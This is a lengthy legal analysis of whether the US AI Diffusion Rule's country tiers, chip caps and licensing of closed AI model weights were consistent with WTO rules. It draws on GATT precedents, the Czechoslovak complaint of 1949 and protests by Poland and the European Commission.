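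Read literally, GATT Article XI:1 covers US restrictions on chips shipped to Poland from a third country. It forbids restrictions by "any contracting party" on exports to another member's territory, and it does not require the goods to start out in the territory of the government imposing the restriction. The words "sale for export" may also support this reading. If Nvidia negotiates the sale from California, part of the restricted transaction takes place in the United States, wherever the chips are loaded.

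The United States would answer that a government restricts exports from its own territory, just as it restricts imports into its own. The exception for critical shortages supports this, since it refers to products essential to "the exporting contracting party" and so assumes that the restricting government is also the exporter. On this reading, Taiwan might object to American interference with its companies, but not under Article XI.

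The literal reading seems slightly stronger. The shortage exception deals with only one kind of restriction, and the American reading would let a government use its control of technology to block a sale that it could not lawfully block at its own ports. Still, the GATT's drafters probably did not have such a rule in mind in 1947, and a cautious panel might prefer to decide the case on chips shipped from the United States.

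In its complaint about the earlier controls, China says the foreign direct product rule "compels" other members to follow US policy. Russia asked to join those consultations, citing the effect on goods made outside the United States, and Taiwan asked to join, citing its large share of the world chip market. The United States accepted Taiwan's request but refused Russia's. The question about foreign-made goods is still open after the November 2026 repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, because BIS kept the foreign direct product provisions.

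## Whether the country tiers broke the non-discrimination rules

Two GATT rules against discrimination between members could apply to the tiers. Article I:1, the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule, covers trade advantages in general, and Article XIII covers quotas and other quantitative restrictions. Defences aside, the AI Diffusion Rule very probably broke both. A German-owned data centre in Germany could buy any number of H100s without a licence, while Swiss buyers shared a national cap on the same chip. A claim against the headquarters test would be harder to win, because that test partly sorted buyers by ownership.

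A panel that had already found a breach of Article XI might not decide whether the tiers broke either non-discrimination rule. In *Semi-Conductors*, the European Economic Community (EEC) also complained that Japan monitored exports to only 16 countries. The panel found that once a measure broke Article XI, it no longer mattered whether Japan applied it evenly. A complainant should still plead discrimination, because Article I:1 covers formalities as well as restrictions. A claim under it would survive even if the United States persuaded the panel that Article XI bans only quota licences.

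### The case under Article I:1

If a member gives an advantage to a product destined for any country, Article I:1 requires it to give the same advantage "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product destined for every WTO member. A complainant would have to show that the rule fell within the article's scope, that it gave an advantage to chips going to some countries, that chips going elsewhere were like products, and that the United States withheld the advantage from those chips or attached conditions to it.

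Article I of the GATT covers "all rules and formalities in connection with importation and exportation", which includes export licensing. The WTO's *Article I General Most-Favoured-Nation Treatment*, an official digest of GATT decisions, describes a 1992 case about US duties on Brazilian footwear. The panel held that even the procedures for revoking a countervailing duty, a tariff that offsets a foreign subsidy, were rules connected with importation.

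The footwear case also shows that an advantage can be modest. The panel found one where the United States had automatically backdated the revocation of duties for some countries, without requiring them to request a review. Tier 1 buyers received a much larger advantage, since they could skip the licence application.

The footwear panel ruled that better treatment under one procedure cannot make up for worse treatment under another. That ruling would count against any argument the United States might make that Tier 2 had advantages of its own, such as the small-order exception. Buyers in Tier 1 could also use that exception, so it gave Tier 2 no advantage over them.

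Likeness is often the hardest element to prove, but an H100 bound for Zurich is identical to one bound for Frankfurt. Even products that differ somewhat can count as like products. In 1981 Brazil challenged Spain's tariff on unroasted coffee, which was 7 percent for some types and zero for milder ones. Spain pointed to differences in taste and aroma, but the panel found that all the types were like products, partly because people drink coffee mainly in blends. The United States could argue that the risk of diversion is higher in some countries, but Article I:1 does not allow a member to treat identical goods differently because of their destination. It does allow different treatment for different goods, so BIS's decision to control only the more powerful chips raises no MFN problem.

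GATT Article I also requires members to extend trade advantages to one another "immediately and unconditionally". In a 1952 case, Belgium had exempted certain goods from a levy if they came from countries with a family allowance system like its own. The panel held that Belgium had to extend the exemption to all GATT members, and that whether another country's system satisfied Belgian law was irrelevant. BIS's first criterion for Tier 1, that a government had taken measures to prevent diversion, likewise depended on the other country's policies.

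A more recent case concerned the extra duties the United States put on steel and aluminium in 2018. It cited national security but exempted some countries. In December 2022 a panel ruled for China, concluding that the exemptions for Australia, Argentina, Brazil and South Korea gave those countries' products an advantage that the United States had not extended to all members (WTO, 2022). The journalist Kanaga Raja reported that the same three panellists also ruled against the measures in cases brought by Norway, Switzerland and Turkey.

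Those cases concerned tariffs on imports, and the reports are not binding because the United States appealed them to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The reports still make it hard to argue that Article I:1 does not apply once a government says it is acting for security reasons.

The MFN rule has exceptions for free trade agreements and for preferences given to developing countries (Shackleford 2025, *MFN*). Neither would justify the country tiers. Of the 18 Tier 1 partners, only Australia, Canada and South Korea have free trade agreements with the United States, and BIS put Chile, Israel, Mexico and Singapore in Tier 2 even though they have such agreements too. Tier 1 is not a preference for developing countries either.

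### Criteria that any country could meet

The United States would probably argue that the tiers were based on conduct, and that any country could have earned a place in Tier 1 by meeting BIS's two criteria. It could cite the 1978 fruit and vegetable case, in which it argued the opposite and lost on that point. The EEC had set a minimum import price for tomato concentrate and required importers to lodge a security deposit, but it waived the deposit if the exporting country guaranteed the minimum price. The United States argued that this was conditional MFN treatment. The panel disagreed because every import needed a guarantee, and it did not matter whether the importer or the exporting government provided it.

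In a 2014 dispute over the European Union's rules on seal products, the Appellate Body also held that Article I:1 permits conditions unless they harm the competitive opportunities of like products from some members.

The tomato ruling would apply to the AI Diffusion Rule if BIS had required the same guarantee from every buyer. If a Swiss company could have signed the German company's certification and received chips on the same terms, the United States could have said that it cared only about the promise. But BIS did not accept the certification from buyers in Tier 2, however strict their own security or their government's export controls. It published a list of countries, with no procedure for joining it.

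A 1981 beef case is a closer match. The EEC suspended an import levy on high-quality grain-fed beef that came with a certificate of authenticity. Any country's beef might have met the quality standard, but the only agency authorised to issue certificates was American and certified only American meat. The panel found a breach of Article I because the certificate requirement shut out like products from elsewhere. In the same way, a Tier 2 government might have met BIS's criteria in substance and still had no way to obtain the benefit.

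BIS's second criterion, whether a country has an "ecosystem" in which firms will use AI to advance the interests of the United States and its allies, weakens the American argument further. A government can pass an export control law, but it can't easily prove that its country meets this criterion. Even if BIS applied the criterion honestly, it was judging countries, and every buyer's access to chips depended on the result for their country.

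### Czechoslovakia's complaint of 1949

The United States has also argued that Article I does not require uniform formalities for security controls. It first did so in 1949, when Czechoslovakia challenged an American licensing system a little like the tiers. The WTO's *Article XXI*, a database entry on the dispute, records that the US export schedule of October 1948 sorted destinations into groups. Exporters could ship freely to some and needed licences for others. A Commerce Department official told Congress that shipments to Western Europe were getting licences "fairly freely", while those to Eastern Europe were "carefully restricted".

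Czechoslovakia alleged breaches of Articles I and XIII, among others. The GATT's member governments, the Contracting Parties, heard the complaint at Annecy, France, on 8 June 1949. The GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) records the Czechoslovak delegate's argument that a government that controlled exports had to apply the same formalities to every member that wanted to buy. The American delegate answered that Article I "would not require uniformity of formalities" for security restrictions. He added that the controls affected only 200 of some 3,000 groups of goods.

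The other delegates mostly avoided the point. Cuba's delegate thought the Article I question needed no answer because the security exception in Article XXI overrode that article. Britain's thought every country must be the final judge of its own security. The Canadian chairman then declined to put the Article I question to a vote because the United States had defended itself under exceptions to that article. He instead asked whether the United States had failed to carry out its GATT obligations through its export licensing. Seventeen governments, including the United States, voted no. Czechoslovakia voted yes, India, Lebanon and Syria abstained, and two members were absent.

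A panel could not ignore this vote, because the treaty that created the WTO requires the organisation to be guided by the GATT members' past decisions. But the decision is a single sentence that gives no reasons, and the members had different reasons for their votes. Pakistan's delegate, for example, said he had voted against Czechoslovakia because it had not proved its facts.

The vote therefore carries some weight on the security exception but very little on Article I. If anything, the chairman's reasoning helps a complainant. He described Articles XX and XXI as exceptions to the general rule in Article I, and if that rule did not cover security controls, Article XXI would have been unnecessary in that case.

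The facts also differ. In 1949 the United States was restricting exports of militarily useful goods to the Soviet bloc, whereas the new burdens of the AI Diffusion Rule fell mainly on countries that the United States did not regard as adversaries. Several allied governments protested their placement in Tier 2.

### Jaffe's doubts

Jaffe thinks China would struggle to win an Article I claim against the earlier chip controls, even though he accepts that they look like MFN violations at first sight. His main reason is that no panel has ever ruled on whether security-based export controls break Article I. South Korea made such a claim in its abandoned complaint against Japan but barely developed it.

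Jaffe also points out that export controls have coexisted with the MFN rule from the start. In 1949, Western governments set up a committee to coordinate controls on the Soviet bloc, and a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has coordinated controls on arms and dual-use goods since 1996. He believes this history gives such controls a presumption of legitimacy that would be hard to overcome.

This history supports the AI Diffusion Rule less than it supports controls that many governments have agreed on. The United States adopted the rule alone, and the tiers did not follow membership of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Switzerland and India, both members, were in Tier 2, while Taiwan was in Tier 1 without being a member.

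GATT members have also sometimes recorded their tolerance of a practice that broke the MFN rule. In 1955 West Germany told a working party that its law gave special customs treatment to diplomatic supplies only on a reciprocal basis, which Article I did not allow. Many other countries had the same practice, and the working party saw no reason to change it. Governments have made no comparable statement about tiered export licensing. The closest is the 1949 vote, in which the chairman kept Article I off the ballot.

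Jaffe also notes that the complainants in the rare earths dispute did not invoke Article I, and takes this as a sign that governments do not consider it suitable for attacking export controls. A simpler explanation is that the article did not fit their main grievance, which was that China's quotas favoured industry inside China over foreign buyers in general. Article I deals with discrimination between foreign countries, which is the kind a system of tiers involves.

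Jaffe's doubts are a good reason for a complainant not to rely on Article I alone. But they are mostly about how governments and panels have behaved, and he identifies no words in Article I:1 that exclude security controls.

### Caps for some countries and none for others

Article XIII:1 forbids a member from restricting exports of a product to another member unless it "similarly" restricts exports of the like product to all third countries. The WTO's *Article XIII Non-Discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions* shows that panels have preferred this article to Article I when a quota discriminates. In a 1989 dispute over the EEC's limits on Chilean apples, the panel treated Article XIII as the more specific rule. A panel would therefore probably test the caps under Article XIII and the licence exceptions under Article I.

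Chips for an eligible Tier 1 buyer needed no licence and did not count against any cap, which weakens a possible US defence that the licence requirement was the same for the whole world.

An earlier apple dispute suggests how strictly a panel might read "similarly". The EEC had suspended imports from Chile while negotiating voluntary limits with other Southern Hemisphere suppliers. In 1980 a panel found that the restrictions were not similar, partly because Chile's was mandatory and unilateral while the others were voluntary and negotiated. All those suppliers faced some limit, so their treatment differed less than that of a country with a cap and a country without one.

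Governments have also behaved as though they needed permission to exempt a group of partners from export restrictions. In 1952 the six members of the European Coal and Steel Community asked the other GATT members for a waiver from Article XIII so that they could restrict coal and steel exports to other countries without restricting exports to one another. They got the waiver, which is the only Article XIII waiver recorded in the WTO digest. The United States had no such waiver for its treatment of Tier 1 countries.

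### One cap for Malta and Malaysia

Article XIII:2 requires a government that divides up a quota to aim for a distribution of trade as close as possible to the shares countries could expect without the restriction. The paragraph refers only to imports, but Article XIII:5 extends the article's principles to export restrictions "in so far as applicable". Each country's chip allowance should therefore roughly match what it would otherwise have bought.

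Malta and Malaysia had the same default cap, although Malta has a little over half a million people and Malaysia about 34 million. The cap came to roughly one H100 for every 11 people in Malta and one for every 680 in Malaysia. Population is only a rough guide to demand for AI chips, but Malaysia was also one of Southeast Asia's main locations for new data centres. A trade forecast would have been very unlikely to give the two countries equal shares.

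BIS did not claim to base the caps on each country's expected trade. It called them "uniform default country allocations" and said they would limit diversion and encourage companies to seek validated status. Those may be good reasons for a cap, but they are unrelated to expected trade.

Malaysia could argue that Article XIII:2 obliges a government to aim at expected shares, and that BIS had a different aim. A complainant would not need to prove what Malaysia's cap should have been. The 1989 apple panel declined to rule on the actual size of the quota shares.

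The United States would have some reasonable answers. The import rules assume a single quota that several suppliers share, whereas BIS set no worldwide total, so any part of Malta's cap left unused did not reduce Malaysia's. Validated data-centre operators also had their own allowances outside the caps and could have built where demand was highest. This would have brought actual sales closer to the pattern that Article XIII:2 requires, at least if enough operators had met BIS's security requirements. A panel could also decide, based on the words "in so far as applicable", that the formula for import shares does not carry over to a security control.

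The claim about the size of the caps is therefore less certain than the claim that some countries had a cap and others had none. Malaysia would have a stronger case comparing itself with Germany, which had no cap, than with Malta, which was also capped.

A challenger could make a smaller complaint about timing, but it would be unlikely to succeed. The 1989 panel condemned the EEC for publishing a quota share for Chile and declaring it full on the same day. BIS also backdated its caps slightly, by counting exports from 13 January 2025, two days before it published the rule, but no country's cap was full when the rule came out. BIS let certain shipments already in transit on 15 May 2025 proceed under the old rules if they were completed by 16 June. Article XIII:3 gives similar protection to imports in transit.

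### Higher caps in return for assurances

Tier 2 governments could get higher caps by giving assurances about protecting the chips, which again raises the question of conditions. If a government had not yet given these assurances, an exporter that wanted to exceed that country's cap was supposed to give BIS the names of officials there whom American officials could approach. A company's access to chips thus depended on a bargain between its government and the United States.

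GATT officials objected to comparable bargains at least twice. In 1968 the GATT's Director-General advised that if the members that had signed a code improving the rules on anti-dumping duties applied it only to one another, they would be adding a condition to a clearly unconditional obligation. In 1973 Hungary proposed lower tariffs on goods traded under co-operation contracts. According to the WTO digest, the GATT secretariat thought this also looked like conditional MFN treatment. Neither opinion was a ruling, and in the Hungarian case the secretariat stressed that interpreting the treaty was a matter for governments.

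In 1980, a GATT panel found that Norway had breached Article XIII by agreeing on market shares with six textile suppliers and giving no share to Hong Kong. According to the WTO, the head of the GATT secretariat had said in 1961 that a bilateral agreement could never justify ignoring the non-discrimination rules, and that the GATT treated import and export restrictions alike in this respect.

The United States has a stronger defense here under the tomato ruling than it does for the Tier 1 list. An assurance about protecting chips is a kind of guarantee, and any Tier 2 government could at least offer one. If BIS had published the terms and promised the full increase to every government that accepted them, the arrangement might have been lawful, at least between Tier 2 countries. But BIS kept discretion over whether to grant an increase and how large to make it, so two governments could have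 given identical assurances and received different caps. Even a doubled cap would have left a country worse off than those in Tier 1, which had no cap.

No government had obtained an increase by July 2025, so a complainant could rely only on the rule's text. That text probably made the increase a conditional advantage.

### Destination or ownership

Articles I:1 and XIII:1 require comparing goods by destination. The headquarters test depended on who owned the buyer, and the United States could argue that this is a different kind of distinction, which neither article forbids.

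The United States could cite a 1991 panel report on tuna, although the GATT members never adopted it. The case concerned special conditions the United States had set for "Dolphin Safe" labels on tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific, where Mexico's entire fishing zone lies. Mexico called this discrimination. The panel disagreed because the conditions depended on where a boat had fished and applied to boats from any country. Under American customs law, a fish's origin was the country where the boat was registered.

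The argument works for some of the rule's effects. A Swiss-owned data centre in Frankfurt could not use the licence exception open to a German-owned one, but chips for either were destined for Germany. Switzerland would therefore have trouble showing discrimination against chips bound for Switzerland. Germany could complain that the ownership test reduced its imports, but France and Japan faced the same test, so Germany was treated no worse than they were.

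The rule treated the same chip and the same owner differently depending on the destination. A German group could receive H100s in Frankfurt without a licence, but for its data centre in Zurich it needed a licence or validated status for orders above the small-order allowance. Similarly, a large American cloud company with universal validated status could place up to half of its computing power in Germany but no more than 7 percent in Switzerland. The headquarters test cannot explain either difference, because the owner's headquarters is the same in both countries' cases.

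The caps are less clear-cut, because BIS presumed approval for buyers "headquartered or located" in Tier 1. On that wording, the German group's data centre in Zurich needed a licence but might have escaped the Swiss cap. The United States could then argue that the cap, too, depended on where the owner was headquartered. But BIS set a separate total for each country and planned to count the chips licensed to each destination. Most buyers restricted by a Swiss cap would also have been Swiss companies ordering chips for Switzerland. In the seal products dispute, the Appellate Body found that rules discriminated in their effects even though they did not name any country's goods, and a panel could take the same approach to the caps.

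A complainant should therefore base its case on chips imported into its own territory. The services agreement might offer a better claim for the Swiss-owned data centre in Frankfurt, because that agreement's MFN duty protects foreign suppliers as well as their services.

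## Allies placed in different tiers

The AI Diffusion Rule placed members of both the European Union and NATO in different tiers, and it put most US free trade partners in Tier 2. Several of these governments protested, but as far as the public record shows, none filed a WTO complaint. An ally has no stronger claim to equal treatment than any other WTO member, but its alliance could weaken the US defence in a WTO dispute by making the security reasons for restricting that country harder to believe.

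### Who was in and who was out

Ten of the EU's 27 members were in Tier 1: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament briefing *US export controls of AI chips* lists the other 17: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Czechia, Slovakia, Hungary, Austria, Slovenia, Croatia, Romania, Bulgaria, Greece, Cyprus, Malta, Portugal and Luxembourg. All were in Tier 2 except Cyprus, which was in Tier 3.

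Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025) pointed out in *USA nakładają ograniczenia na eksport zaawansowanych układów scalonych*, a commentary for a Polish foreign policy institute, that the restricted group included every country that has joined the EU since 2004.

| Group | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU members (27) | 10 | 16 | 1 |
| NATO members other than the United States (31) | 12 | 19 | 0 |
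| US free trade partners (20) | 3 | 16 | 1 |

The 19 NATO members in Tier 2 were Albania, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Turkey. The 16 US free trade partners in Tier 2 were Bahrain, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Israel, Jordan, Mexico, Morocco, Oman, Panama, Peru and Singapore. Nicaragua, also a US free trade partner, was in Tier 3.

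BIS never explained these choices country by country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* infers an unofficial second filter. On this account, Washington wanted partners whose re-export controls and enforcement mirrored its own, and it regarded parts of Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as diversion risks. CSIS also suggests that Switzerland's neutrality and India's history of nonalignment counted against them. These are reasonable guesses, but a panel would want evidence that BIS applied such a filter.

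### The problem for the EU's single market

Goods normally move between EU countries without customs checks, and EU law requires no export licence for most sensitive technology sent from one member state to another. The rule would have added a US permission requirement to that trade.

Suppose a German cloud company bought 5,000 H100s under the Tier 1 exception and later wanted to sell 2,000 of them. Under the certification it had signed, it could sell them freely to an eligible French company but needed BIS's permission to sell them to a Polish one, even if the Polish buyer wanted to use the chips in Berlin.

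A smaller sale might have been easier because the small-order exception covered re-exports. The German company could perhaps have sent up to 1,700 H100s a year to a buyer in Poland, but the rule did not specify whether using that exception met the certification's requirement for "prior authorization".

The Polish company could have rented the German company's chips to run a model or train a smaller one, but it would have needed BIS's permission to train one of the most advanced models on them.

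Without the certification, a Polish buyer could have avoided Poland's cap by buying through Germany. So once BIS had divided the EU into tiers, it needed to restrict trade inside the single market to enforce the division.

The tiers divided the EU's own supercomputers. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reports that the EU's joint supercomputing body had commissioned nine machines, five of them in countries outside Tier 1. Three planned machines, in Greece, Poland and Hungary, were also outside it. The body is based in Luxembourg, another country outside Tier 1, so on a literal reading of the headquarters test it could not have used the Tier 1 exception even for chips it owned in Finland or Spain.

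This does not mean that the United States broke EU law, because the EU's rules on free movement mainly bind its own members and the United States is not a party to them. The argument that the rule damaged the single market was political and separate from any MFN claim.

### What the EU said

On the day BIS announced the rule, the European commissioners responsible for technology and trade issued the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. They said they were concerned about restrictions on "selected EU Member States and their companies" and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. They had already raised the matter with the outgoing Biden administration and hoped to work with the next one. The statement does not mention the WTO.

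The European Parliament debated the rule on the evening of 11 February 2025. Its members had put a question to the Commission about the division of the single market, and Virkkunen was due to answer, according to the European Parliament's *EP TODAY, Tuesday, 11 February*. The format did not allow for a resolution, so the Parliament took no formal position that night. On the same day, Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) reported in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that the Commission was collecting written comments from member states and trying to coordinate a single response. It also wanted member states to tell it about any talks of their own with Washington.

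Members of the Parliament's trade committee pressed the Commission again on 19 February. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*, some were annoyed that the Commission knew so little about why the rule treated EU countries differently. Leopoldo Rubinacci, a deputy director-general in the Commission's trade department, replied that the United States had "simply not given us an explanation". He said the Commission was trying to negotiate a solution and pointed out that companies did not have to comply until mid-May.

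### What other governments said

Poland left the fullest record of its objections. In March 2025 its deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski (2025), sent parliament a dated list of the government's protests. His ministry knew of no consultation with Poland before the announcement, and he called the country's placement incomprehensible and unacceptable. On 14 January, Polish officials asked US embassy staff why Poland was not in Tier 1, and the staff could not say. Two days later a State Department envoy suggested that the US might review the decision, but gave no details.

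Poland also held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU and used it to urge a common response. According to Standerski, Virkkunen told him that discrimination between member states was incompatible with single market rules and that she expected the United States to put them all in Tier 1. A Polish position paper of 28 January warned that the rule broke the EU's unity as a trading bloc and set a dangerous precedent.

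Other Polish leaders spoke mainly about loyalty. Deputy Prime Minister Krzysztof Gawkowski said Washington did not understand that it had a "loyal ally" in Poland, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*. President Andrzej Duda complained that the United States had put Poland in a "second basket" of less trusted countries, in remarks translated by Small Wars Journal.

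Poland came closest to making a trade-law argument in a radio interview. CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland’s long-term tech planning* (2025) quotes Standerski as saying that American decisions were "often detached from established trade rules". He did not name a treaty, and the protests he later listed did not include any action at the WTO.

No official statement invoking WTO law has surfaced from Switzerland, Portugal, Israel, India, Singapore or Malaysia, though their governments may have objected in private. India, for example, was pursuing a deal. *Trump’s Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* notes that the US and Indian leaders agreed in February 2025 on a roadmap for building AI data centres, which Bean considers totally at odds with the rule.

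Malaysia perhaps had the most to lose. CSIS cites forecasts that its data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half of the 2027 capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips. But the rule eased access for some other Tier 2 countries, in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, that were already under the earlier controls.

The European Commission's protest represented the ten EU members in Tier 1, although their own access was largely secure. China, in Tier 3, used the language of trade law, calling the rule a "flagrant violation of international trade rules" (Eunews, 2025).

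### What an alliance changes in law

The MFN rule protects every WTO member and does not mention alliances. Poland's claim to the same treatment as Germany is therefore no stronger than Vietnam's. The United States also could not defend Germany's better treatment under that rule on the ground that Germany is an ally.

A free trade agreement can give a partner a second set of rights outside the WTO. For example, the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada repeats the GATT's ban on export restrictions. But its security exception is broader than the GATT's, so Mexico might have found it harder to challenge the rule under that agreement than at the WTO.

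The EU is a WTO member in its own right. If it brought the case, the United States could argue that a single member cannot complain of discrimination when ten of its own countries received the advantage. The EU would have two good answers. Poland is also a WTO member, and the EU could compare Poland with Japan or Australia instead of Germany.

Alliances matter more once the United States invokes security, because recent panels have asked whether a measure could plausibly protect the security interest the government claims. A complainant would ask why the United States shares military secrets with a country but limits its data centres. Standerski (2025) wrote in an earlier answer to parliament that Polish cyber teams worked with the National Security Agency, the CIA and US Cyber Command. The United States has also agreed to sell F-35 fighter jets to Poland, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore,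 all of which were in Tier 2.

BIS replied that some risk of theft or diversion exists even in allied countries. This is a serious answer because an allied government may have good intentions but still fail to police the private companies that could divert chips. Unlike fighter jets, which go to an air force under close American supervision, chips go to companies that can resell them or rent them out.

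In some countries the risk was easy to identify. CSIS expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of Malaysian data-centre capacity by 2027. The United States might have had a reason to limit even Poland. A member of parliament asked Standerski whether the limits were a response to Poland's failure to pass a law excluding high-risk technology suppliers. He cited Poland's record on cybersecurity but did not say what the Americans thought of the failure to pass the law.

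BIS's reply is weak because it applies to Germany as well. A risk that exists in every allied country justifies some safeguards everywhere, such as the certification, but it does not explain why Portugal had a cap and Spain had none. All EU members apply the same regulation on exports of sensitive technology, although each country issues its own licences and enforces the rules itself. To defend treating Portugal and Spain differently, the United States would need evidence that they differ in enforcement or in exposure to China. When Poland and the Commission asked, American officials gave them no such evidence.

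Later American statements would also help a complainant. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that when BIS announced the rescission, it said the rule would have undermined relations with key allies. BIS was admitting that the policy was unwise, but not that the security concern was false, since a new administration can weigh the same risk differently.

### Why the allies negotiated

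The timing made diplomacy more practical than a WTO dispute. BIS published the rule five days before Donald Trump took office and accepted comments until the compliance date in May. A government that requested WTO consultations the day after publication would normally have had to wait until mid-March to request a panel, and panels usually take at least a year. Polskie Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025) reports that Standerski expected the new administration to review objections until the May deadline.

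Poland's immediate losses were also small. Wójtowicz and Zaręba estimated that the country had at most 5,000 advanced AI chips, about a tenth of what the cap would let it buy through 2027. They warned of longer-term harm but recommended negotiation, if possible alongside American critics of the rule such as Nvidia.

Tier 2 governments could also negotiate for higher caps, which the White House offered to those that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. A government hoping for a higher cap or promotion to Tier 1 had reason to avoid a lawsuit, because a public fight over whether American security claims were genuine might hurt its chances.

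EU countries could not really make the decision themselves, because the Commission conducts trade disputes for the whole bloc. Poland would have needed the Commission to act, and it was already dealing with Trump's tariff threats. At the committee meeting where Rubinacci discussed chips, members spent much of the time on steel and aluminium.

Allies have brought cases against US security measures before, so loyalty alone does not explain their restraint. Norway and Turkey, both NATO members, won their cases against the 2018 steel and aluminum tariffs, as did Switzerland, but the United States appealed, which left the rulings without legal force. Swiss officials considering a challenge to the chip caps would have known that their earlier win had achieved little.

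Diplomacy produced a result in four months. Brussels Report's *Securing AI Chips in the Global Race to Build AI Hubs* says that after the rescission announcement, a European Commission spokesperson welcomed Washington's recognition that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries. The United States could hardly treat the absence of a WTO complaint as consent, given the 1983 ruling on French import quotas, and the allies had objected to the chip rule from its first week.

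## Whether WTO law covers exports of closed model weights

WTO law probably covers exports of closed model weights, but the treaty that applies depends on how the weights are sent and who receives them. A drive loaded with weights is a good, and requiring a licence to export it very probably broke Article XI of the GATT, before considering any defences. Weights sent over a network look more like part of a service. The GATS has no general ban on export restrictions, so it would do little for a foreign customer that wanted a copy of the weights, but it could help a foreign data-centre company that wanted to host them. TRIPS is almost irrelevant here. WTO members have never settled whether an electronic file is a good or a service, and no panel has considered the question for AI models.

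### What the control covered

BIS added an entry to the US control list, numbered 4E091, for the parameters of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. It used training computation as a rough proxy for a model's abilities, a choice that matters more to the security defence than to classification. The count included fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, but not the work of collecting data. For a simple network, BIS gave this formula:

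operations = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of data items used in training. If the formula holds for large language models, one with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion fragments of text.

The rule made it hard for a developer to stay under the threshold by training on another model's output. If more than a tenth of the training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished, the operations used to train that model.

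The rule required no licence to export published weights, however large the model. Closed models were also exempt if they were trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the best published model using published methods. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free to download. Both exemptions applied to every destination, so neither raises an MFN problem.

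All other closed weights above the threshold needed a licence for every country. But the licence exception that covered chips also let companies based in Tier 1 receive these weights without a licence anywhere outside Tier 3, if the facility was secure enough. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulations, sets out the conditions. The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave. If an interface could leak the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to narrow, well-defined requests.

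BIS presumed denial for companies based outside Tier 1, which had no equivalent of the small-order allowance or the country cap for chips. The rule's preamble describes the policy differently, with a presumption of denial for every application in one place and a presumption that depended on the destination in another. The regulation itself, which is binding, refers to the end user's headquarters.

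### Models trained outside the United States

The control also covered weights that had never been in the United States. Under a new foreign direct product rule, a model trained abroad needed a US licence if the chips or servers used to train it were subject to US controls. To apply this rule, BIS treated a data centre as a plant, its chips as "major components" of the plant, and the weights as an item the plant produced. Later fine-tuning on uncontrolled equipment did not remove the licence requirement.

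A Brazilian company that trained such a model in São Paulo on H100s would have needed a US licence to copy the weights to its own servers in Zurich or to give them to another company in São Paulo. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial in both cases. A French company that trained the same model in Paris could have copied the weights to its own secure servers in Zurich without a licence.

Renting American servers would not have solved the Brazilian company's problem, because taking the finished weights home would have been an export. BIS also told cloud providers that training a covered model for a company based outside Tier 1 was a warning sign.

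### One developer, three countries

Suppose a US developer wants to store its newest weights in France, Switzerland and Brazil to run the model closer to its customers. It first considers building its own data centres, then using those of a local company with no foreign parent. All the facilities meet the security conditions.

| Who runs the data centre | France | Switzerland | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
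| The US developer | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| A local company | No licence | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

The data centre's location makes no difference when the developer runs it. The results in the second row differ only because the local companies have their headquarters in different countries. A French company's data centre in Zurich could have received the weights without a licence, but a Swiss company's data centre in Paris could not.

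The rules for weights differ from the chip rules, which treated the same owner differently in Germany and Switzerland. The US argument that it sorted buyers by ownership rather than destination is therefore much stronger for weights. A complainant would need a treaty that protects companies as well as goods.

### Drives and downloads

Articles I and XI of the GATT apply to any "product" destined for another member but do not define the word. A storage drive is clearly a product. The licence requirement covered weights on a drive as well as weights sent over a network, so at least part of it restricted exports of goods. The requirement was a clearer restriction than many of the chip licences because it carried a presumption of denial for most foreign companies.

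The United States might reply that the drive is only packaging for the information that the control targets, and it could cite customs practice in support. According to the WTO secretariat's report on AI and trade, *Trading with Intelligence* (2025), members may choose whether to include the value of software in the customs value of certain physical media that carry it. A customs officer might therefore value a drive holding a billion-dollar model at the price of a blank drive.

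Customs valuation determines how much duty to charge on a drive holding model weights, not whether the drive is a good. In a 2009 case that the United States brought against China, the Appellate Body applied China's commitments on trade in goods to its rules on importing films. China had argued that it was regulating film content, not goods, but the Appellate Body answered that rules on who may import the content also determine who may import the reels that carry it. The same reasoning would apply to a drive that carries model weights.

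A file sent over a network is harder to call a product. A complainant would argue that the file is the same and has the same uses however it is delivered, so the treaty obligation should still apply. Goods need not be solid objects, since the international tariff classification has a heading for electricity. The complainant could also quote BIS's description of weights as something a plant produces.

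However, BIS listed weights under "technology" and described AI models as software programs, though neither label would bind a panel. The WTO report also counts against the complainant, because its discussion of subsidies separates hardware and AI-enabled products, which are goods, from "AI software itself". The report disclaims any authority to interpret the treaties, but a panel would probably be interested in how the secretariat's specialists classify software.

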